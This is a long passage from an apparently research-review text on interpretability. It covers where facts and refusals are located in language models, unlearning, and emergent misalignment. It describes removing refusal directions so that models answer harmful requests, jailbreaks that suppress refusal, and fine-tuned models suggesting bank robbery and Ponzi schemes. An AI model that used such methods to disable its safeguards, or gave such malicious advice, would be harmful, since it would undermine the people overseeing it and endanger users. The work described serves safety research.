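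Their own conjecture that a model could store any fact equally well in any of the middle MLP blocks weakens that inference. If the conjecture is right, a successful edit shows that a block can hold the new fact, but the old one may have been stored somewhere else.

### Edits that succeed elsewhere

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. Many of these facts seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, the range that researchers usually edited. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved.

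If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, it should work better where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

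Those two percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the choice of layer predicted success mainly by distinguishing the last layer from the others, and tracing had little variation left to explain. But the result held for other measures of success and for other editing methods, where the choice of layer explained less. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the model to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject. This last task has little practical use, but it copies the conditions of causal tracing, and even there tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance.

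Their explanation is that tracing finds where the model carries information about the fact during a run, while editing depends on where a change can override that information. Since each layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer may outweigh what several others contribute. They summarize the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

The low correlation could also arise because the trace is unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. These are only a few examples, but if rewording often moves the peak by several layers, a trace of one prompt is a poor guide to which single layer to edit.

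Later results vary by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with strong tracing effects were also the best ones to edit (a correlation of 0.98). The match was much weaker in Dream (0.33), where edits worked over a wider range of layers than tracing picked out. Three localization methods agreed with one another in Dream, so a quirk of causal tracing doesn't explain the mismatch. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing layers chosen by causal tracing with editing the last three layers of Gemma 3. Tracing improved each of the three main scores by less than half a point. On finer tests, it gained four points for whether edits generalize and lost more than two for whether they stay contained.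 *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses gradients for the old and new answers, rather than tracing, to choose the layer to edit.

### Activating a dormant pathway

Hase and colleagues left open how an edit could succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) proposed a mechanism in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which they first show in a small network. The input x feeds three hidden units, and the output is y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃. Units h₁ and h₃ copy x, while h₂ is always 0, so the output equals x and the signal passes through h₃. Unit h₁ is called disconnected because it varies with the input but can't affect the output. Unit h₂ is called dormant because it could affect the output but never varies.

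Patching h₁ or h₂ alone does nothing. But a researcher can also patch along a direction, which replaces only the part of the activation that lies along it. Suppose the direction is halfway between h₁ and h₂, and the researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1:

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the direction | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

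The two runs differ by 4 in h₁. The patch spreads that difference over both units, adding 2 to each, and h₂ then raises the output by 4. The output equals what patching h₃ would have produced, although h₃ still holds 1 and h₂ has a value it never takes in normal operation.

In GPT-2 small, an MLP block's 3,072 hidden activations feed only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues studied the MLP block in layer 8 during the name task. It sits between heads that signal which name to avoid and heads that read the signal, but earlier work had found that it contributes little. They used gradient descent to find the direction whose patching most changed the choice of name. Patching along it cut the margin between the names by 46.7%, but only by 13.5% once they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Patching the whole block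 slightly increased the margin. They could also find an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. Patching along a direction in the residual stream cut the margin by 140.7%, and still by 127.5% after a similar removal.

The connection to fact editing is algebraic. For an activation x, a ROME edit adds (bᵀx)a to the block's output, so it reads one number along the direction b and writes a multiple of the vector a. Changing an activation along a single direction v likewise reads one number along v and writes a multiple of Wv. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, changing the activations along one direction can closely approximate a ROME edit. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the change almost completely stopped working. Conversely, they showed that each patch along a single direction has a matching ROME-style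 edit.

An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that never stored the fact, because it gives the model a new way to produce the answer. This is fine for editing, which is meant to change the model, but a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) first object to the test of removing the disconnected part. In the toy network, they apply it to h₃, which both teams agree carries the signal. Part of the h₃ direction is also disconnected, because lowering h₂ by 1 while raising h₃ by 2 leaves the output unchanged. With that part removed, patching from input 5 into input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject h₃.

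This shows that the test isn't enough by itself, but doesn't address the other evidence about the block in layer 8, which is that patching the whole block fails and that random weights work. Wu and colleagues agree that the block carries hardly any information about the names' positions. Patching along the direction flipped the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything.

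They also argue that such effects are normal when representations are spread over many units. Makelov and colleagues partly concede this, since rotating the axes of the toy network's hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction take over the role of h₃. But they reply that heads and MLP blocks in a real model do different jobs, so an explanation shouldn't freely mix their activations. As with Erramilli's compiled programs, the conclusion depends on the choice of basis.

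In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. In a separate criticism, Wu and colleagues argue that many directions could make a model return one particular answer, and that none of them would explain how it recalls facts in general. This is a good reason to distrust the directions as explanations. It also supports the warning about edits, because a ROME edit aims at one particular answer too. If many directions can produce the new answer, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the old answer was stored.

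### Removing knowledge

A model may still hold a fact after an edit overrides it, which matters more when the aim is to remove private data or dangerous knowledge. Many methods for removing knowledge, called unlearning methods, first locate the weights to change. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested the assumption that this step helps in controlled experiments and concluded that it does not hold. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions removed knowledge as well as changing the located ones.

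Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, got a more favorable result by locating the knowledge differently. Unlearning was more robust, including against retraining, when they changed only the MLP blocks that look up a fact than when they changed only components chosen for their effect on the output. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) suggests that knowledge is a favorable case because circuits in MLP blocks tend to stay in place during further training.

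All of these studies had to infer where the knowledge was stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this by choosing the location in advance. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on text about a group could change only the 5% of eligible weights randomly chosen for that group. They then applied unlearning methods to try to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

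They measured precision by scoring each weight on how the method had changed it, then computing the probability that a weight holding the unwanted data would score higher than one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the best of three leading methods, reached 0.515. Yet in the model's output, it suppressed the addresses nearly as well as a simple method that was given the right weights and scored 0.915.

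Boglioni and colleagues then separated the methods by retraining each model briefly on other people's details and counting how many of the removed addresses came back. The method with the right weights leaked the fewest, but SimNPO resisted retraining equally well for phone and driver's license numbers. The setup is also artificial, as Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge, because ordinary training need not confine a fact to any small set of weights. Still, the experiment shows that a method can suppress an answer while mostly missing the place where training put it.

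*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) repeated its localization with different random seeds and found average overlaps of 65% to 74% between the selected modules. Without a known location to compare against, this consistency doesn't show that the modules are the right ones, because a method could be just as consistent and still choose the wrong modules every time.

### Adding refusals through selected weights

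The same question arises when developers want to add a behavior. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, tried to make models refuse one category of harmful request without refusing harmless ones. They scored the output channels of the MLP blocks with path-averaged attribution patching, contrasting a refusal with a compliant answer to the same harmful prompt, and kept the top 15% or 20%. They then fine-tuned two copies of the model, one to refuse and one to comply, changing only the weights of those channels. Finally, they added a multiple of the difference between the two copies' weights to the original model.

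They compared this with the same procedure on all the channels, and with the same procedure on the lowest-ranked ones. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless ones:

| Model and category | Before | All channels | Top-ranked | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, crime | 42.2 / 1.2 | 86.0 / 15.4 | 83.6 / 2.6 | 65.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sexual | 8.4 / 1.2 | 63.6 / 3.8 | 63.8 / 7.2 | 46.2 / 1.8 |
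| Gemma-3-4B, crime | 34.8 / 0.4 | 83.0 / 3.0 | 90.8 / 2.8 | 79.8 / 2.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B, sexual | 8.0 / 0.4 | 75.0 / 3.4 | 74.2 / 3.2 | 70.6 / 3.2 |

Kasliwal and colleagues emphasize the first row, where restricting the edit removed most of the unwanted refusals. The second row shows the opposite effect. Across all five categories on Llama, editing the top-ranked channels produced about 20 points more refusals of harmful requests than editing the lowest-ranked ones. They take this as evidence that attribution found causally relevant components. But they tuned the edit's strength for the top-ranked channels and reused it for the others. Editing the lowest-ranked channels also caused fewer refusals of harmless requests in four of the five categories, so part of the gap may reflect a weaker edit.

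On Gemma, the average gap was under 4 points. Editing the channels that attribution ranked lowest raised refusals of sexual requests from 8% to 70.6%, nearly as high as editing the top-ranked ones. These comparisons don't include an edit of equal size to randomly chosen channels, which would show more directly how much the ranking adds. Each result also comes from a single random seed. The ranking appears to help with selectivity in some cases, but the Gemma results are evidence against the idea that refusal can be changed only where attribution locates it.

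### Interpreting a successful or failed edit

A successful edit shows that a change of that size in that place is enough to alter the output. It is evidence about where the fact is stored only when compared with other results. If equally large edits elsewhere do clearly worse, related answers change as they should, and the old answer doesn't return after retraining, then the edit has passed tests it could have failed if it had overridden the stored fact instead of replacing it.

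A failed edit is often less informative. ROME probably does poorly in the last layer of GPT-J because it targets the subject's last token, and no later attention head can carry the change to the end of the sentence. That problem has nothing to do with where the fact is stored. A failure may also mean that the method was too weak or that the model holds a second copy of the fact. In the experiment by Boglioni and colleagues, even the method that was given the right weights left some addresses recoverable. A failed edit is evidence against a location mainly when the researcher has shown that the same edit works on a fact known to be stored there.

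## Refused requests: where the refusal is computed

In the experiments on facts, researchers could check an edit against a known right answer. Refusals have no such reference. To refuse, a model has to detect that a request is harmful (the judgment), select refusing over answering (the decision), and produce words like "I can't help with that" (the writing). Changing any of these can turn a refusal into an answer, so the output doesn't show which one a researcher has found. Developers need to know which, because a model that fails to detect harm needs a different repair from one that detects it and answers anyway. The decision may also have no separate location in the network.

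### From one direction to many

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that they could control refusal in chat models with a single direction, the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing it from the residual stream made models answer harmful requests that they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

The direction also affects mistaken refusals. Maskey and colleagues found that removing it from Llama-3.1-8B cut mistaken refusals from 55% to 25%, but cut correct ones more, from 65% to 20%. Steering designed for each task, such as translation, eliminated the mistaken refusals, but correct ones still fell to 30%. The two kinds of refusal therefore seem to share some computation.

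It is tempting to conclude that refusal is a single variable and that this direction is where the network keeps it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether the direction is unique. Instead of averaging, they used gradient descent to search for directions that control refusal in both ways and leave answers to harmless requests alone. They found whole regions of them, which they call concept cones. A cone is built from a few perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_N and contains every mixture

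r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no weight λ is negative and at least one is positive. With two basis directions, the cone is the quarter-plane between them, so it already contains infinitely many directions. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose sampled directions controlled refusal, although the weakest samples got worse as the dimension rose.

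Looking for a direction that controls refusal is therefore an ill-posed way to find its cause. Averaging acts as regularization by picking one of infinitely many solutions. But a single mechanism could still account for all these directions. Suppose one later component responds to the total activity along b₁ and b₂. Adding any mixture of the two raises that total, so every direction in the cone would trigger the same component.

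Wollschläger and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking for representationally independent directions, meaning that removing either of two directions leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged in every layer. They didn't rely on perpendicularity because removing one of two perpendicular directions changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. They found several independent directions that affected refusal much more than random directions did. Removing several together had more effect than removing one, which they take as evidence of distinct mechanisms.

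That conclusion may be too strong. The test tracks the directions but not the components that read them, so two independent directions could still feed the same later component. The team also trained every direction on the same target texts, generated by steering with the original direction, and they acknowledge that shared targets may limit how distinct the mechanisms can be. Gradient descent can also find directions the model never uses, as Makelov and colleagues showed for GPT-2. However, Wollschläger and colleagues found that adding text to a harmful request could weaken one of the independent directions, so the input can at least affect it. They had optimized the text to do this, though, and ordinary requests may not have the same effect.

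### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse requests that are incomplete or beyond their abilities. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety categories were more similar to one another than to the direction for incomplete questions.

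Despite these differences, adding the directions had much the same effect. The test set contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and the unsteered model refused half of each. In Gemma, adding any of the eleven directions raised both refusal rates above 90%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control for whether a model refuses, and that they differ mainly in how it refuses. For example, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person led to replies stressing that it isn't human, and the one from incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion.

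The similarity is partly a ceiling effect, since refusal rates near 100% leave little room for differences. The direction for incomplete questions in Qwen-7B-Chat was an exception, leaving both rates near 50%, where they had started.

Removing the directions gave less uniform results. On a common set of refused requests, removing any single category's direction reversed at most 14% of refusals in Gemma and 39% in Llama, but removing one of them reversed 73.5% in Qwen. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories reversed between 70% and 87%, depending on the model. So most of the directions were sufficient to produce a refusal but few were necessary, as one would expect if refusal has several causes that are each enough on their own. Another possible explanation is that a researcher can add a direction as strongly as needed, but removing it takes away only what was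 already there.

Cheng and colleagues traced the effects of three refusal directions through later layers to examine what the directions have in common. One direction came from averaging and two from training, and their pairwise cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each direction, they ran the same text with and without steering and used path-averaged attribution patching to score the connections that carried the difference. They did this at every point in the reply where the two runs favored different next tokens.

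In Gemma 2 2B, about 900 of 8,790 connections were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. Smaller circuits for one direction and larger circuits for another shared roughly 90% or more of their connections. A circuit found with one direction also worked for the others, while random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect. These results support the idea that different directions feed the same later components.

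The team also froze the attention scores, which determine where each head reads from, at their unsteered values. This reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83% on average across three model families, so the directions work mostly by changing what information the heads copy rather than where they copy it from.

This circuit shows how steering produces a refusal, but the model may compute ordinary refusals differently. The search covered only the layers from the steering point onward, so it couldn't have found an assessment of harm in earlier layers.

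### Noticing harm and refusing anyway, or not

In the usual contrast, the harmful requests are also the refused ones, so the resulting direction may stand for either property. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying a model's mistakes. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the full prompt, which also includes the markers that end the user's turn. They then checked whether each mistake lay closer to the harmful requests that the model had refused or to the harmless ones that it had accepted:

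| Mistake | Closer group at the end of the request | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, accepted | Harmful and refused | Harmless and accepted |
| Harmless request, refused | Harmless and accepted | Harmful and refused |

The activations thus reflect harmfulness at the end of the request and the coming reply a few tokens later.

This shows only what the activations predict, so Zhao and colleagues also steered the models. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the effects of the two directions, the team appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

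The "Certainly" result is good evidence, because a direction that only promoted refusal words would not make a model agree. The "No" result is weaker evidence, because "No" is itself a refusal word and the refusal direction could favor it however the model judges the request. Zhao said in a discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* on the forum LessWrong that without the forced choice, the results can be mixed and the model may ignore the question and decline to answer.

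If harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also barely changed the harmfulness signal. They used that signal to build a detector that was 75% accurate on jailbreaks that use persuasion against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text. *HARC* (2026) instead fine-tunes models to link the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that they more reliably refuse requests they represent as harmful.

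Kompella and Mahajan (2026) found a similar separation in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, while studying why a model refuses harmful requests less reliably in some languages than in English. They used Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model that handles English and major Indian languages. Most of its layers replace the MLP block with many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. In the middle of the network, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests was nearly the same in all six languages tested, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the others. The difference between runs that refused and runs that complied was almost perpendicular to this direction in every layer.

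They conclude that the model's weaker refusals in Indian languages don't come from a failure to detect harm. The evidence for a shared direction is strong, but the harm signal was larger in English (37.4) than in the Indian languages (22 to 25), so weaker detection could still explain part of the gap.

### Refusals in written reasoning

Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model, writes out its reasoning before it answers. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction during a single forward pass, the log-probability of a refusal rose by 1.7 when read from the layer where they added it, but the gain disappeared by the output. When they added the direction at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests that it previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size produced refusals about 13% of the time. In this model, the refusal seems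 to build up as the model writes.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, measured how much the written reasoning contributes. They took 100 harmful requests that a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 always refused, and varied the activations and the reasoning text separately:

| Steered away from refusal | Reasoning text | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
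| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

Changing only the activations left 61% of the refusals in place, and changing only the text left 52%. If the two had acted independently, changing both would have left about 0.61 × 0.52 = 32%, but it left only 6%. The activations and the text therefore each seem to preserve many refusals when only the other is changed. When the activations were changed, removing the text ended 70% of the refusals, compared with 39% when the original text was kept, so the original reasoning was helping to restore the refusal.

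These results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues didn't test which parts of the reasoning matter. Still, the results complicate backward tracing, because a trace from the final answer leads partly to the reasoning text, which the model also wrote. To find where the refusal began, a researcher would have to choose tokens in the reasoning and trace back from each one.

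### Contributions that cancel

Kompella and Mahajan also looked for the components that write the refusal, using two methods. The first was direct logit attribution. The second multiplies each activation by its gradient to estimate its total effect, including effects that pass through later components. The methods gave different pictures of the last two layers:

| Component | Direct contribution | Estimated total effect |
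|---|---|---|
| Experts in layer 17 | −3.0 | Near 0 |
| Experts in layer 18 | +2.5 | +9.5 |
| Attention in layer 18 | −2.0 | −8.9 |

By direct attribution, the layer 17 experts oppose refusal most strongly, but the gradient method gives them almost no net effect. Both methods show that the layer 18 experts promote refusal and the attention heads in that layer oppose it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated model, direct attribution gave attention almost no role, while the gradient method found that attention in layer 40 opposed refusal as strongly as the experts in layer 47 promoted it.

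The second method is also only an estimate. The two layer 18 effects in Sarvam-30B differ by 0.6, so a 10% error in either could reverse which one appears larger. Kompella and Mahajan therefore intervened by halving the output of the layer 18 attention. The model then refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 1 of 35 harmless ones, and its predictions of ordinary text hardly changed. This is good evidence that attention in that layer suppresses refusal. But reducing the output to a quarter produced fewer refusals (37%) and damaged the text predictions much more. If the heads only opposed refusal, weakening them further should have produced more refusals.

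Editing only the highest-ranked heads had no detectable effect. The model refused 0% to 6% of the requests, compared with 3% before editing, although most replies reached the length limit before the model had either refused or complied. Similarly, in the over-refusal experiments on Llama, patching single heads rarely reversed a mistaken refusal, but steering one late layer prevented most of them. Maskey and colleagues tested 15 heads on 10 correct refusals, and none of the heads reversed any of them. Ten cases are too few to show a difference between correct and mistaken refusals, because a head that reversed a quarter of correct refusals would still have a 6% chance of reversing none in ten trials.

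Steering a late layer can change whether a model refuses without changing its judgment of the request or its decision to refuse, because the steered direction may represent only the words that open a refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found such a direction in a late layer of Qwen3-1.7B, for questions that the model can't answer rather than harmful ones. The direction distinguished refusals from wrong answers, but the tokens it most promotes are typical openings of a refusal, so the paper interprets it as a commitment to those words rather than general self-knowledge about what the model can answer.

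### Features that act only when others are suppressed

Removing a single component may also have little effect because others take over, as the backup heads in GPT-2 do. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for this kind of self-repair among SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They began with latents that point in nearly the same direction as refusal, then narrowed them to sets whose ablation turned refusals into harmful answers.

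Many latents in these sets had been inactive on the prompts, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma. Setting an inactive latent to zero should do nothing, so the team removed them from the sets and repeated the ablation. The number of refusals it reversed fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama, out of 861 prompts, and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. The inactive latents must therefore have become active once the others were suppressed.

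Some latents become active only when an experiment first suppresses several others, so methods that rank components by their activity on a normal run miss them. Attribution patching, for example, gives a score of zero to any latent that is inactive in both of the runs it compares.

It is less clear that these latents are backups for the decision to refuse. To narrow the sets, Prakash and colleagues measured how much each group of latents changed the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as many refusals do. This measure favors latents involved in writing the reply. Most of the latents they kept had descriptions related to programming or punctuation, and only some concerned harm or violence. The team suggests that the descriptions may be poor or the latents may represent general grammatical structure. Heavy ablation could also have activated some latents by pushing the model into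 states it never normally enters.

### Training changes where refusal is found

The components that matter for refusal may also depend on how a developer trained the model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse harmful requests in three ways. The first was imitation of example answers, and the second was imitation of answers that include reasoning about safety. The third, preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then used attribution patching and activation patching to find the components with the largest effects on refusal:

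| Model | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One attention head, opposing refusal | One late MLP block, promoting refusal | Spread across MLP blocks |
| Gemma-2-9B | Spread evenly | Uneven, mostly MLP blocks | Spread evenly |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLP blocks, promoting refusal | One late MLP block, opposing refusal | Late MLP blocks, promoting refusal |

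A refusal circuit found in one model is therefore a poor guide to another, even when both started from the same base model.

Some of these differences may be noise. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the ranking of components in Gemma was stable after training with reasoning (a correlation of 0.93), but not after plain imitation (0.45) or preference optimization (0.39). Some instability is expected because components with nearly equal effects have no clear order. The same trained model also refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts in one run but not the other. The team trained with a fixed random seed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the components would differ between two models trained in the same way.

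Nguyen and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing layers for steering. The first selected layers with the largest difference between harmful and harmless requests relative to the size of the activations, and the second selected layers with the largest effects in activation patching. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, steering toward refusal lowered the success rate of jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points in the first set of layers and 5.8 in the second. In the Qwen model trained by plain imitation, the reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points.

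This result resembles Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing a fact doesn't show which layer is best to edit. The patching effects peaked in late layers, which would happen wherever the refusal is computed, because copying the whole residual stream late in the network copies a nearly finished answer. The result also fits the experiments of Kasliwal and colleagues, who could add refusals to Gemma by editing even the lowest-ranked channels.

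Steering single heads was not an effective way to improve safety. In Gemma, steering the strongest head barely reduced jailbreaks, and in Llama it made the model repeat itself. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the Gemma result to self-repair by other heads with similar effects.

### Accurate predictions without a mechanism

Erramilli studied refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B but did not try to locate where it is computed. His output score was the log-probability of four typical refusal openings minus that of four compliant openings. His components were eight directions, each the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests at a different layer. He steered the model along many combinations of these directions, fitted a map that adds up their separate effects, and used it to predict the score for new combinations, new prompts and a new steering strength.

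The map had only 20 parameters, but it explained 98.3% of the variance in the held-out responses. Adding a term for each of the 28 pairs of directions did not detectably improve its predictions. The map is one of the most successful models of refusal so far at predicting held-out interventions, but Erramilli writes that the result doesn't show that it recovers a represented state or a circuit.

The map describes how the score responds when a researcher pushes the model along directions the researcher chose. Suppose the model computes the refusal in layer 15. A push in layer 5 would change the input to that computation, and a push in layer 23 could override its result. Both would have predictable effects on the score, and a map could fit them perfectly without including layer 15.

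The lack of detectable interactions doesn't rule out backup pathways, because Erramilli added moderate amounts of each direction, whereas backups tend to appear when a researcher removes the main pathway. A map that predicts the effects of adding directions could still be wrong about the effects of removing a pathway. The held-out strength also lay between the two strengths used for fitting and validation, so the test provides little evidence about greater strengths. However, the map may be good enough for a developer who wants to adjust refusal within the tested range.

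### Locating the decision

The evidence is stronger for two of the three parts of a refusal, the judgment of whether a request is harmful and the writing of the refusal. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction predicts whether a request is harmful and changes how the model answers questions about harm. Its counterpart in Sarvam-30B works across languages. Neither result shows which components compute the judgment, because a direction can carry a judgment that earlier layers computed. Kompella and Mahajan identified late components that write the refusal and confirmed the role of attention by intervening on it.

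The most direct evidence about where the model decides to refuse comes from adding the harm direction at different layers. Adding it in layers 5 to 10 of Sarvam-30B's 19 layers produced refusals in 80% to 93% of cases, but the rate fell to 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. The researchers suggest that the model commits to refusing or complying around layers 11 and 12. But the drop could also mean that later layers no longer use the harm direction because earlier ones have passed the information on in another form. The experiment shows roughly where the model stops using this direction, which may be well before it decides.

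A refusal direction computed from runs that refused and runs that complied separated the two kinds of run cleanly, but adding it produced a refusal in at most one of five trials. Five trials are very few, but this is a useful example of a direction that predicts the decision without controlling it.

A better test would compare requests that the model rates as equally harmful but treats differently, such as two weapons questions of which it refuses one. Differences between those runs can't come from the harmfulness rating, so activation patching would isolate what happens after it. To separate the decision to refuse from the writing of the refusal, the researcher would look for a component whose output predicts whether the model refuses but whose inputs don't, and check that patching this output changes the reply even when the refusal is worded differently. If no single component passes, the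 researcher would have to patch groups of them, since the decision may be spread over many attention heads, several layers or the written reasoning.

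## Misaligned answers after fine-tuning on bad advice

When a behavior appears after brief fine-tuning, a researcher can compare the model with its earlier version, whereas a researcher tracing a refusal usually has only the finished model. Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

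Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning a model on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other topics also leads it to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The car advice doesn't mention bank robbery, so something inside the model must connect the two.

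### Comparing latents before and after

Wang and colleagues looked for that connection with an SAE of 2.1 million latents for a middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. Subtracting these latents reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

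The strongest of the ten latents is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a persona, so the team called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. The team suggests that the model learned many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. On this account, fine-tuning makes a malicious character more active because that raises the probability of bad car advice, and the model then shows the character's other behavior too.

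The change in the toxic persona latent's activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which Wang and colleagues' evaluation did not yet detect any misalignment. Steering shows that the latent can control the behavior. These results don't show where the model computes a harmful answer, and Wang and colleagues say that finding out may require analyzing circuits.

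The shortlist was also a crude filter. None of the nine latents whose activation rose the most made the final ten, which included the latents ranked 340th, 401st and 573rd. A latent whose activation hardly changed would have missed the shortlist, however strongly it affected the answer.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 follow-up, examined the 1,000 latents whose activation fell the most during fine-tuning. The latent that fell the most is normally active at the start of every assistant reply. Adding it back reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models without making them incoherent. However, suppressing latents of this kind in the original model often caused little misalignment. OpenAI therefore describes the toxic persona latent as a driver of misalignment and the helpful-assistant latents as protection against it.

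The second half of that description is less certain. The added vector was 0.4 times as long as a typical activation, which may be much more than fine-tuning removed. A shift that large toward the assistant's usual manner could override the misalignment whatever its cause.

### Scoring latents from a bad answer

Dupre la Tour and Mossing developed a method that needs only the misbehaving model. It starts from a bad completion C and estimates how much each latent contributed to it. The loss L is the negative log-probability of C, so a higher loss means the model is less likely to write C.

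At token t of the prompt, a middle layer's activation aₜ has component aₜ·dᵢ along latent i's direction dᵢ. If replacing this component with its average over many prompts, ā·dᵢ, raises the loss, the latent was helping to produce C.

As in attribution patching, they use the gradient to estimate the effect instead of running the ablation for every latent. The ablation changes the component by (ā − aₜ)·dᵢ. For each unit of change, the loss changes by about gₜ·dᵢ, where gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to aₜ. Multiplying the two gives the score:

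δ = −(gₜ·dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā)·dᵢ)

The minus sign is there because the score measures the activation minus the average, while the ablation moves the activation in the opposite direction, toward the average. δ is averaged over the tokens of the prompt.

Suppose the component is 5, its average is 1, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.2. Then δ = 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 0.8. The ablation would raise the loss by about 0.8 and cut the probability of C to e^(−0.8), or about 45%, of its original value.

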